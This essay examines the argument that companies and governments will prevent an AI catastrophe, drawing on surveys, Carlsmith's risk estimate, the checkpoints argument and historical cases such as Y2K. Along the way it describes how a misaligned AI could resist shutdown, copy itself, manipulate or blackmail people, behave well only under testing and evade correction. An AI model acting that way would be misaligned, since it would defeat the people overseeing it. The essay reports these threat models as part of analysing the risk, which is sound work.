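# "Companies and governments won't let it happen": the argument that institutions will prevent an AI catastrophe

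## The objection and the argument it answers

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day kill everyone, or take control of the future from humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists, politicians and heads of AI companies signed it.

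Many people respond to warnings of an AI catastrophe by saying that companies, governments or the public will act in time to prevent it. We call this the institutional-response objection. Other sceptics may think that machines will never become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or that they will have no harmful aims. Someone who makes the institutional-response objection can accept that both are possible and still expect people to see the trouble coming and stop it.

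### The short argument for catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to reserve "existential" mainly for extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. The wider meaning suits the objection better, because institutions would also have failed if people survived but no longer decided anything. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans in planning, persuasion and most other kinds of thinking.

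The argument then runs as follows, close to the form in which Swoboda and colleagues give it:

1. Companies are building more and more capable AI, and may eventually build a superintelligence.
2. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system's aims may not match theirs. The usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.
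3. A misaligned system may resist correction. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and keeps its aims unchanged. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. A system that can improve itself may gain ability very fast, because each improvement helps with the next. I. J. Good described this process, an "intelligence explosion", in 1965.
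5. A misaligned superintelligence could foresee and defeat human attempts to regain control, which would make the result permanent.

Misalignment is the more prominent worry in the literature, but accidents and misuse could also lead to catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a system designed to invent medicines generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. "They won't let it happen" is a possible reply to both dangers, but it is harder to defend in the case of misalignment, where people may have to stop a system that is working against them.

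The argument leaves room for people to intervene by declining to build the system, testing it before giving it any power, or shutting it down at the first sign of trouble. How much time they would have depends heavily on the claim about self-improvement. Regulators and engineers would get many chances to notice a fault if abilities grew over decades, but perhaps very few in an intelligence explosion.

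### How people put the objection

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they disagreed with the extinction statement, and published their answers in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. One respondent did not see why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". Another was satisfied "as long as AI is being regulated". A third reasoned that companies can clearly control what their AI does, because most of them have managed to filter out illegal or sexual content.

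The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the objection its shortest public form in 2018, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that one can always imagine a malevolent and tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer", and that "the way to deal with this threat is straightforward: Don't build one." He also found it absurd that people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. Much of the extract denies that the danger is real, arguing that intelligence brings no desire to dominate and that superintelligence is a muddled idea, but "Don't build one" would still apply if the danger were real.

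"Don't build one" is advice, though, and it answers the warning only if people will follow it. Many of those who give the warning would agree with the advice. Pinker came closer to a prediction when he called a machine that single-mindedly pursued one goal "unlike anything a technologically sophisticated society would ever invent and empower" (quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*). The obvious reply is that a company could build such a machine unintentionally, by setting out to make a useful product and discovering the misalignment afterwards.

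Roberts (2016), in *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*, reported that Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, scorned films in which machines enslave humanity. Schmidt argued at the time that people would notice computers getting out of hand and turn them off.

He has since changed his mind about much of this. DailyAI's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2023) reports that he called AI an "existential risk" in May 2023, although he explained the phrase as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", which falls short of an existential catastrophe as defined above. He has said that companies' safeguards "aren’t enough", as Futurism reported, and has proposed an international body modelled on the UN's climate panel. Fortune quoted him on the off switch again in December 2024: "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging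 it." This time he added that people must make sure the AI cannot counteract the attempt. City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* reports that he went further at an event held by a think tank he founded, saying that computers "don’t have to listen to us anymore".

Schmidt still believes in unplugging, but he no longer assumes that the option will always be there. In 2016 he treated the off switch as a reason not to worry, and by 2024 he treated it as a safeguard that somebody had to prepare in advance and maintain. His change of mind does not refute his earlier view, but it does show which premise most needs support, namely that people will still be able to intervene when they finally want to. Swoboda and colleagues restate the objection formally in terms of "checkpoints", which are points on the way to catastrophe at which people could still intervene.

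It is also unclear who "they" are in "they won't let it happen". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects humanity as a whole to rally. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence, describe other answers in an online supplement, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* They report that policymakers they met in Washington often believed the companies had their AI under control, while people in the industry regularly told them that regulation would fix the problem. These are two campaigners' impressions from 2025, not survey results. But if the pattern is widespread, it would be a real weakness in the argument, because each group's confidence would rest on work that the other group is not doing.

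### How common this faith is

Few people state the objection when a pollster asks about extinction. In Rethink Priorities' original 2023 survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In the follow-up, with a new sample, 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their written reasons by theme. The most common reasons were that other problems matter more (36%), that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%), and that AI is not a threat yet (21.6%). Only 8.8% wrote that AI would remain under human control. Judging by the published percentages, that is about 30 people, or less than 3% of all respondents. Many of them thought that a machine can only do what its programmers tell it, and fewer mentioned regulation.

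This count probably understates how many people trust institutions to prevent a catastrophe. Rethink Priorities noticed that many respondents went straight from "AI cannot do this now" to "we need not worry now". That inference depends on another belief, possibly that people could respond quickly enough once the danger came closer.

Newer surveys measure a related attitude, trust in the institutions that would have to act. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers confidence in both government and companies, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in businesses in general, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) comes closest to the objection because its survey asked people for a prediction.

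| Survey of US adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026, 5,119 people | Confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% have not too much or none (62% in 2024) |
| Same survey | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% have not too much or none (59% in 2024) |
| CBS News, May 2026, 2,064 people | Will US government policy make sure AI is used in appropriate ways? | Two-thirds: certainly or probably not |
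| Gallup, 2026 | Trust in businesses "to use AI responsibly" | 27% have a lot or some (31% in 2025) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% have not so much or none |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average across countries was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. The trust behind the objection is therefore common outside the United States. But many of the leading AI companies are American, and Singapore's government has little direct power over them.

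None of this shows that American institutions will fail. "Using AI responsibly" covers hiring, privacy and many other issues unrelated to extinction, and people's answers partly reflect their politics. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats and Democratic leaners with little or no confidence in the government on AI rose from 54% to 74% between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, it fell from 70% to 61%. A change in regulators' technical competence is unlikely to explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

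Distrust can also push institutions to act. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a September survey of 2,140 adults in which about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About four in ten trusted neither major party on the issue. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) described a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the following month, in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought that the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough.

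Polling on the danger itself gives a rough upper limit on how many Americans could confidently hold the objection. The firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for *Politico* in mid-September 2026, just after leading AI executives had issued public warnings. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Nobody who gave one of those answers can be sure that institutions will prevent it, so at most 37% could be. That 37% must include people who are calm for other reasons and people with no opinion.

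Such figures depend heavily on the question's wording. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When YouGov asked how concerned people were that a technology "will cause the end of the human race", 41% were very or somewhat concerned.

People can also worry about AI without putting pressure on politicians. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Confidence in a rescue cannot explain the gap, because these worried voters think extinction is likely. Some may feel helpless, like the Minnesota truck driver who told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it". The gap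 is a problem for any version of the objection that relies on public demand. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper on how to communicate AI risk, similarly concluded that prominent warnings in earlier years had won attention, but that there was little strong evidence they had increased public interest in regulation. Both findings predate the warnings of September 2026, and public priorities may have shifted since.

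Trust and distrust of institutions are weak grounds for a forecast, and some experts have offered better ones. One argument is that companies have a commercial reason to keep AI under control, because they make money from AI that does what customers want. Another is that AI will do visible but survivable harm before it can do anything worse, and that governments will respond with regulation, as they have with other dangerous technologies. A third is that firms and public bodies take so long to put a new technology to real use that society will have time to find the faults and adapt.

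## What must be true for institutions to prevent a catastrophe

These three arguments all forecast what institutions will do. In conversation, people also use "they won't let it happen" to judge how dangerous AI is now, or to suggest that nobody else needs to get involved. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

### Three claims in one sentence

The evidential claim is that companies and governments would already have acted if AI were so dangerous, so it probably isn't dangerous. The predictive claim is that AI may well become dangerous, but institutions will act in time. The practical claim is that nobody else needs to act, because institutions will.

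The evidential claim treats the absence of drastic action as evidence that AI is not on course for catastrophe. This inference works only if a real danger would have made such action more likely. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that AI is on course for catastrophe. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that institutions would have acted by now if it were, and a 5% chance if it were not. Their inaction should then lower her estimate to about 2%. But if she thinks the chance of action in the dangerous case is only 10%, her estimate should fall only to 9.5%. The claim therefore depends on the belief that institutions react early. Moreover, heads of AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement and went on building, so their continued work does not show that they see no danger.

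The predictive claim does not follow from the evidential claim. Institutions might respond promptly to dangers that are already visible, in which case their calm would be a fair sign that today's systems are safe, but they could still miss a danger that grew within a few months inside one company. The two claims are also in tension. People who expect institutions to act later often explain the current inaction by saying that it is too early, but if it is too early for institutions to act, their inaction is very weak evidence about future danger.

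The practical claim also doesn't follow from the predictive one. A forecast that institutions will act usually depends on people finding the faults, drafting the laws and pressing for them. If those people stop work because they have heard the forecast, it is no longer justified. Climate scientists avoid a similar confusion by separating the warming expected under present policies from the warming expected after various cuts in emissions. "The risk from AI" can likewise mean the risk if society carries on as before, or the risk that remains after everything society will probably do about it. Someone can think the first is high and the second low, and still want more people working on the problem. The practical claim needs a further premise, that extra effort would change nothing or wouldn't be worthwhile.

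### The checkpoints argument

The formal version of the objection by Swoboda and colleagues, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, has three premises:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after its development had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building the superintelligence at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, developing a fully automated economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
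3. Whenever humans reach a checkpoint, they have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that humans have the ability to prevent the catastrophe by making appropriate decisions along the way.

The first checkpoint comes from Pinker's "Don't build one" and the last from Schmidt's 2016 remark. The middle three come from a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Blake Richards and three co-authors. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, computer chips and data centres, so it would want to preserve humanity, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. They added that only a fully automated economy would remove this dependence, and that the world is so far from having one that people would get many chances to reconsider.

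Even if all the premises are true, they show only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, so the prediction that people *will* prevent one needs further support.

Swoboda and colleagues have different objections to checkpoints before and after a superintelligence exists, and they think the ones after it exists offer little protection. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into military networks that no one had given it access to. It could keep copies of itself in many places, and it might be so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

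Much of this follows from the definition of a superintelligence, which assumes an AI that could out-plan and out-persuade whoever tried to stop it. A defender of the objection can reply that the first dangerous systems may be much less capable than that. Joseph Carlsmith, who is himself worried about the risk, gives this reply some support in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He points out that a system can outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best human organisations, especially organisations with well-behaved AI of their own. To become more capable, the system may also need computing power, physical experiments, and chips from factories that cost billions of dollars to build, all of which take time and are hard to hide.

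Defenders of this argument should not rely too heavily on the AI's need for human help, because an AI could get that help without humanity's consent. Carlsmith notes that it could pay people, including some who are willing to break the law, or use promises, persuasion or blackmail. Richards and his co-authors show at most that an AI would need some people's cooperation for a long time.

Swoboda and colleagues consider the checkpoint before a superintelligence exists more promising, but they say it depends on two assumptions. The first is that people can recognise when they are about to build something dangerous. Developers have found it hard to predict which abilities a new model will have, and they understand little of how their models work inside. Some tools for looking inside a model produce plausible but misleading explanations. The second assumption is that everyone capable of building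 such a system will cooperate to avoid building it, even though competition gives companies a reason to play down the risk.

The paper's main evidence on cooperation is how companies responded to a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit where one of the paper's authors works. No leading AI company paused. The paper infers that companies which would not pause when AI earned relatively little are unlikely to behave responsibly when much more is at stake. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that declined to pause before it saw a danger could still stop once it saw one. The point about money is harder to answer, since a pause costs companies more as their AI earns more.

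### Six conditions and their arithmetic

An opportunity to intervene leads to a successful intervention only if several things go right:

1. People notice the danger. Carlsmith observes that a system which wants people to deploy it has a reason to behave well in tests, so good results may reveal little about its aims.
2. Enough of the people who matter agree that it is real. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, assess the risk so differently that at least one of them must be badly wrong.
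3. They want to act, even if a rival might gain from their restraint.
4. They are able to act. A laboratory can easily shut down a system that it catches opening a Bitcoin wallet. Getting rid of one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be far harder.
5. They act in time.
6. The measure they choose works. Developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that they can detect.

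A response can meet the early conditions and still fall short. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments discussed it at the highest levels from the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet climate change is still getting worse. Carlsmith finds the comparison sobering, but says harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its source.

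Suppose each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. An attempt to prevent the catastrophe then has about a 26% chance of succeeding (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). To reach 90% in a single attempt, each condition would need about a 98% chance of holding.

Defenders of the objection will reply that society gets more than one attempt. If it gets three independent attempts and needs only one to succeed, the chance that all three fail is 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74, or about 40%. That leaves about a 60% chance of success, more than double the 26% chance with one attempt.

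The gain shrinks if the attempts fail for the same reason. Governments that hold back at the first checkpoint because they fear falling behind a rival country will probably have the same fear at the second and third. A condition is "shared" if it either holds in every attempt or fails in every attempt. The table shows the results for different numbers of shared conditions, with each condition having an 80% chance of holding.

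| Assumption | Chance of preventing the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One attempt, six independent conditions | 26% |
| Three independent attempts, one success is enough | 60% |
| Three attempts, one shared condition | 56% |
| Three attempts, three shared conditions | 45% |
| Three attempts, all six conditions shared | 26% |
| One attempt, six conditions that hold or fail together | 80% |
| Three separate dangers, each needing its own success | 2% |

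If three attempts share one condition, the chance of success falls only slightly, but that condition limits how high it can go. For example, if there is a 20% chance that governments will never want to act, no number of further checkpoints can raise the chance of success above 80%. If the attempts share all six conditions, the second and third do not raise the chance of success at all.

The objection is stronger if the conditions *within* one attempt tend to hold or fail together. A frightening accident, for example, could make people notice the danger, agree about it and want to act at the same time. In the extreme case, where all six conditions always hold or fail together, an attempt is as likely to succeed as any single condition is to hold. Someone who expects a clear alarm can therefore put the chance of success well above 26% without thinking any single condition is more likely.

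The last row does not assume that one success is enough. In an online discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a 2024 paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, one participant argued that every highly capable AI, not just the first, has to avoid catastrophic misalignment. A lasting worldwide ban might count as a single success, but if one faulty system is shut down, another company can still build one.

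All these figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the 80%. Splitting the conditions more finely would also lower the result, unless the probability of each rose to compensate. The table shows that two people can agree about how competent institutions are and still reach very different forecasts, because they disagree about how many chances there will be and whether the failures have a common cause.

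### Where the objection enters an estimate of the risk

Carlsmith also multiplied probabilities, but to estimate the chance of catastrophe. He wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. The report is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

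| Premise | Probability | What institutions could change |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Regulation, liability and public backlash make doubtful systems less attractive |
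| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier incidents, market pressure and regulation lead people to prevent it |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | The world acts after the damage and contains it |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

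The institutional-response objection applies to the third, fourth and fifth premises. If a reader thinks the 65% probability for the fourth premise underrates governments and companies, and halves it to 32.5%, the total also halves, to about 2.6%. Halving the probabilities of all three premises gives a total of about 0.6%. The objection can therefore greatly lower the estimate, but the estimate reaches zero only if the reader is certain that institutions will succeed at one of these stages.

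This adjustment can count the same institutional response twice, because Carlsmith had already allowed for institutions when he chose his numbers. He gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false largely because he expected warning shots (harmful but survivable events that alert people to a larger danger) and because companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. To justify a further cut, an objector has to show that Carlsmith gave these factors too little weight.

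The first two premises also lower the estimate, because the 5% includes a good chance that nobody would be able to build such systems by 2070, or would have much reason to. A reader in 2026 who thinks both premises are now practically certain would get 9.9% from the other four. Halving the probability of the fourth premise would then bring the estimate down only to 4.9%.

Carlsmith warns against taking the figures too seriously. His total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for each premise, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% partly "depending on my mood". He also describes a bias in arguments with many steps: people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the total. The bias that makes catastrophe look less likely in his calculation also makes rescue look less likely in a calculation with six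 conditions for success.

### Does the case for doom assume a passive society?

Some critics think the most pessimistic forecasts are mainly forecasts about how people will behave. In 2023 the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz wrote that the argument of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, was "almost more about sociology than computer science/security". As he understood it, MIRI expected people to react too late and fail to coordinate, and governments to be feckless. He thought the argument seemed overconfident because nobody can predict society that well.

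Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied on behalf of the pessimists in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Bensinger said his pessimism came from two technical problems: alignment, which is giving an AI the aims its developers intend, and what he calls deployment, which is using such an AI safely in a world where other people can soon build dangerous ones. He claimed to need only weak assumptions about society, for example that if fifty large companies, picked at random, could use dangerous AGI, at least one would.

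Bensinger could therefore accept that the public might panic and that governments might ban a lot of AI. He guessed that a panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or twenty with great luck, but he still expected catastrophe if it arrived in 2055 instead of 2035, because the technical problems would still need solving. Of the six conditions, he has no firm view on whether people will notice the danger and want to act, and his doubts are mostly about whether anything they do will work.

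The writer Stefan Schubert had made a related criticism of Bensinger's earlier list, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. By his count, nine of its ten reasons were about the nature of AI and only one was about society's response. Schubert thought such a list made a good case for taking the risk seriously but a poor one for predicting ruin, because a forecast has to allow for what people will do. He also argued to Bensinger that whether AI leads to doom is uncertain because it depends on society's response, which is itself uncertain.

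Bensinger granted much of this and called uncertainty about society one of the largest reasons he still had any hope. But he thought that if survival requires people to do something far harder than they have ever done, a forecaster can be confident that they will fail without knowing exactly how. He also thought present inaction supported the opposite conclusion to the one in the evidential claim. He argued that a society that adapted well to unusual dangers would start early and leave itself a wide margin, so the lack of preparation is evidence that ours does not adapt well.

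Bensinger's reply works against anyone who thinks pessimists forgot about governments. It is less convincing as a reason to leave society out of the argument, because it assumes there are fifty companies, and the risk depends on that number. If each company independently has a 5% chance of using dangerous AGI, the chance that at least one does so is 92% with fifty companies and 14% with three. Governments could affect the number of companies, perhaps by controlling the supply of specialised chips. Yudkowsky has conceded something similar. In 2021 he wrote that buying a significant amount of time would take an effort on the scale of the Second World War, and that the world would not come close to making one. He later gave some weight to the argument that advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, in which one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential machines. That might reduce the necessary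 cooperation to the level of the First World War, which is still an enormous demand, but its size depends partly on industry and politics.

### What divides the experts

If Bensinger is right, optimists and pessimists should disagree more about how AI will develop than about human nature. Two studies have investigated what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's reasoning into conclusions and their supporting premises, and a third model combined their work. This produced 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, 209 of them about existential risk. The study then paired every optimistic conclusion on existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different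 speaker, and used the models to find the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

Disagreements about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots, followed by disagreements about what will happen (25.7%), present facts (19.0%) and values (11.1%). For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep pace and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The fifth of the six conditions and the number of attempts depend on much the same questions.

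The appendix lists the causal stories behind each side's conclusions, 38 for the optimists and 32 for the pessimists. Only a few of the optimistic stories concern society's response. In one, four speakers argued that humans can oversee AI and unplug it, and that societies already manage powerful agents with safeguards and laws. In another, two speakers argued that the need for vast computing facilities slows AI down enough for society to observe, debate and respond. Among the pessimists, six speakers argued that complacency and denial delay safety work, and nine that safety and governance lag behind rapid progress. None of the 38 optimistic stories relies on companies' commercial interest in controllable AI, or on regulation that follows visible harm.

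Two of the three expert arguments for the objection are missing from a large collection of podcast interviews with prominent people in the field. Few experts may rely on them, or they may seldom come up because the guests are disproportionately scientists and technologists. Careless extraction is an unlikely explanation, since two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. Koçak and colleagues recorded which arguments people use but did not test whether those arguments are sound.

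In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, and the institute published the results in 2024. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. These forecasts cover only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, not a future where people survive but have lost control.

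The institute identified four main sources of the remaining disagreement: how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop dangerous aims, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how adequately society would respond. Trust in institutions was therefore only part of the dispute. That trust would have to be extremely strong to produce the sceptics' final figure by itself. Halving Carlsmith's 5% five times would still leave 0.16%, slightly above that figure, although his estimate covers a shorter period and a broader kind of catastrophe.

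Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said one reason was that policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find AI systems with dangerous autonomy, including the ability to avoid being switched off, but the institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups' estimates.

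Few of the sceptics seem to have concluded that nobody else needs to act. Many regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

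## Whether predictions of disaster overlook how people will respond

Some worried forecasters lowered their estimates in 2023 because policymakers had begun to take notice. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert had already argued that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how much others will do to avoid them, an error he called sleepwalk bias. His examples included Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and forecasts that the world would run out of some resource.

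Schubert suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The other is that people confuse predictions, which are what someone would bet on, with warnings, which are what will happen unless somebody acts. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse within ten years usually means that it will collapse if nobody repairs it, and she might bet that it will still be standing. Anyone who takes her warning for a prediction will think she is more pessimistic than she is.

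He did not think people always save themselves. After readers objected, he added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
2. It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who would have to act cannot easily observe it. Schubert put the 2008 financial crisis here, and possibly artificial general intelligence.
3. People can see it coming, but voters care more about immediate concerns, as with climate change.
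4. Conflict gets in the way, as before the First World War, or each party leaves the cost of acting to the others.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Schubert guessed that forecasters distinguish too little between cases that meet these conditions and cases that don't, but he didn't measure this bias. One reader pointed out that measuring it would require a representative sample of past predictions, which is much harder to assemble than a list of disasters that didn't happen. Such a list also mixes disasters that people averted with cases where the forecaster was wrong about the danger and cases where people were lucky. Another reader doubted that the Cold War counts as a disaster that humanity foresaw and averted, since nuclear weapons were nearly launched several times.

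### The Y2K bug and the summer of 1914

Y2K, another of Schubert's examples, shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate or stop working. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and worldwide estimates range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

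In September 1999, a US Senate committee feared Y2K breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, which could cause shortages and higher energy prices in America (Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*). Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, described the success at home as expected but the lack of disruption abroad as "somewhat surprising".

Sleepwalk bias may explain part of this mistake. Experts quoted in a press report from 2000, *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, thought they might have underestimated how hard many countries worked in the last few months, and how much help they got from countries that had started early. But the report also mentioned poor data on other countries' readiness. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said Pentagon analysts may have assumed that the rest of the world did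 business as Americans did. If so, the danger abroad was always smaller than they thought, and last-minute work deserves less of the credit.

Sceptics pointed out that Russia, China and some small African countries had spent little on Y2K and had few problems (The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*). But these countries are a poor control group, because they depended less on computers than the United States did. Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, also said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their problems (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Representative Stephen Horn defended the government's spending by comparing it with that of private firms, whose boards, he argued, would never have permitted such waste (Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000)). The firms' spending is good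 evidence that they believed in the threat, but they could have been wrong about its size. According to Slate, no public, private or academic body later investigated whether the money was well spent.

Even if the effort did avert a crisis, Y2K was close to an ideal case under Schubert's conditions. Everyone knew the date, engineers could look for faults by setting a clock forward, and a company that repaired its own systems got much of the benefit itself. Nobody knows when AI might become dangerous, and a company that slows down to make its AI safer may lose customers to one that does not.

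A reader commenting on Schubert's post raised the First World War, which governments failed to prevent. Diplomats and ministers knew that a European war was possible, and more than a month passed between the murder of the Austrian heir on 28 June 1914 and the start of the general war in early August. But Germany's war plan required it to defeat France before Russia's army was ready, so once Russia mobilised, German commanders believed that each day of waiting made defeat more likely. Governments were able to stop, but each feared what would happen if it stopped alone.

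The same reader blamed the 2008 financial crisis on misplaced trust, saying that traders felt free to be reckless because they assumed the monetary authorities had already solved the problem of recessions. If that is right, confidence in institutions helped cause the disaster they were supposed to prevent. Schubert replied that he had never denied that sleepwalking happens, but thought it happened less often than people expect.

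### Will anyone sound the alarm?

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky published in October 2017, makes the best-known argument that people will not react in time. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Each student looked to the others to see whether this was an emergency, and saw people trying to look calm.

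Yudkowsky argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but that an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that AGI would never have such an alarm, because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". Even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Yudkowsky added that any public panic about AI would be "uncorrelated with real timelines except by total coincidence".

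He also proposed a "law of continued failure," under which an institution that is failing badly now will not suddenly become competent after the next shock. Y2K is some evidence against this, at least if the repairs mattered, because many of the companies and governments that had let two-digit years build up in their systems fixed them before the deadline.

In November 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that events had begun to prove this kind of pessimism wrong. He thought many stories about AI catastrophe depended on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In one of them, written by Marius Hobbhahn in 2022, an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people and another AI tries to escape from its data centre, but the public forgets as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert had objected to that story too, saying that people understand oil spills and would be far more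 disturbed by harm from a new technology that they did not understand and was getting more powerful every year.

Barnett's evidence was the response to AI in 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI safety, Britain's AI safety summit, hearings in Congress, heavy press coverage, the letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. This response came when AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He took the timing as a sign that impressive language models had prompted it, more than any campaign by people worried about AI risk.

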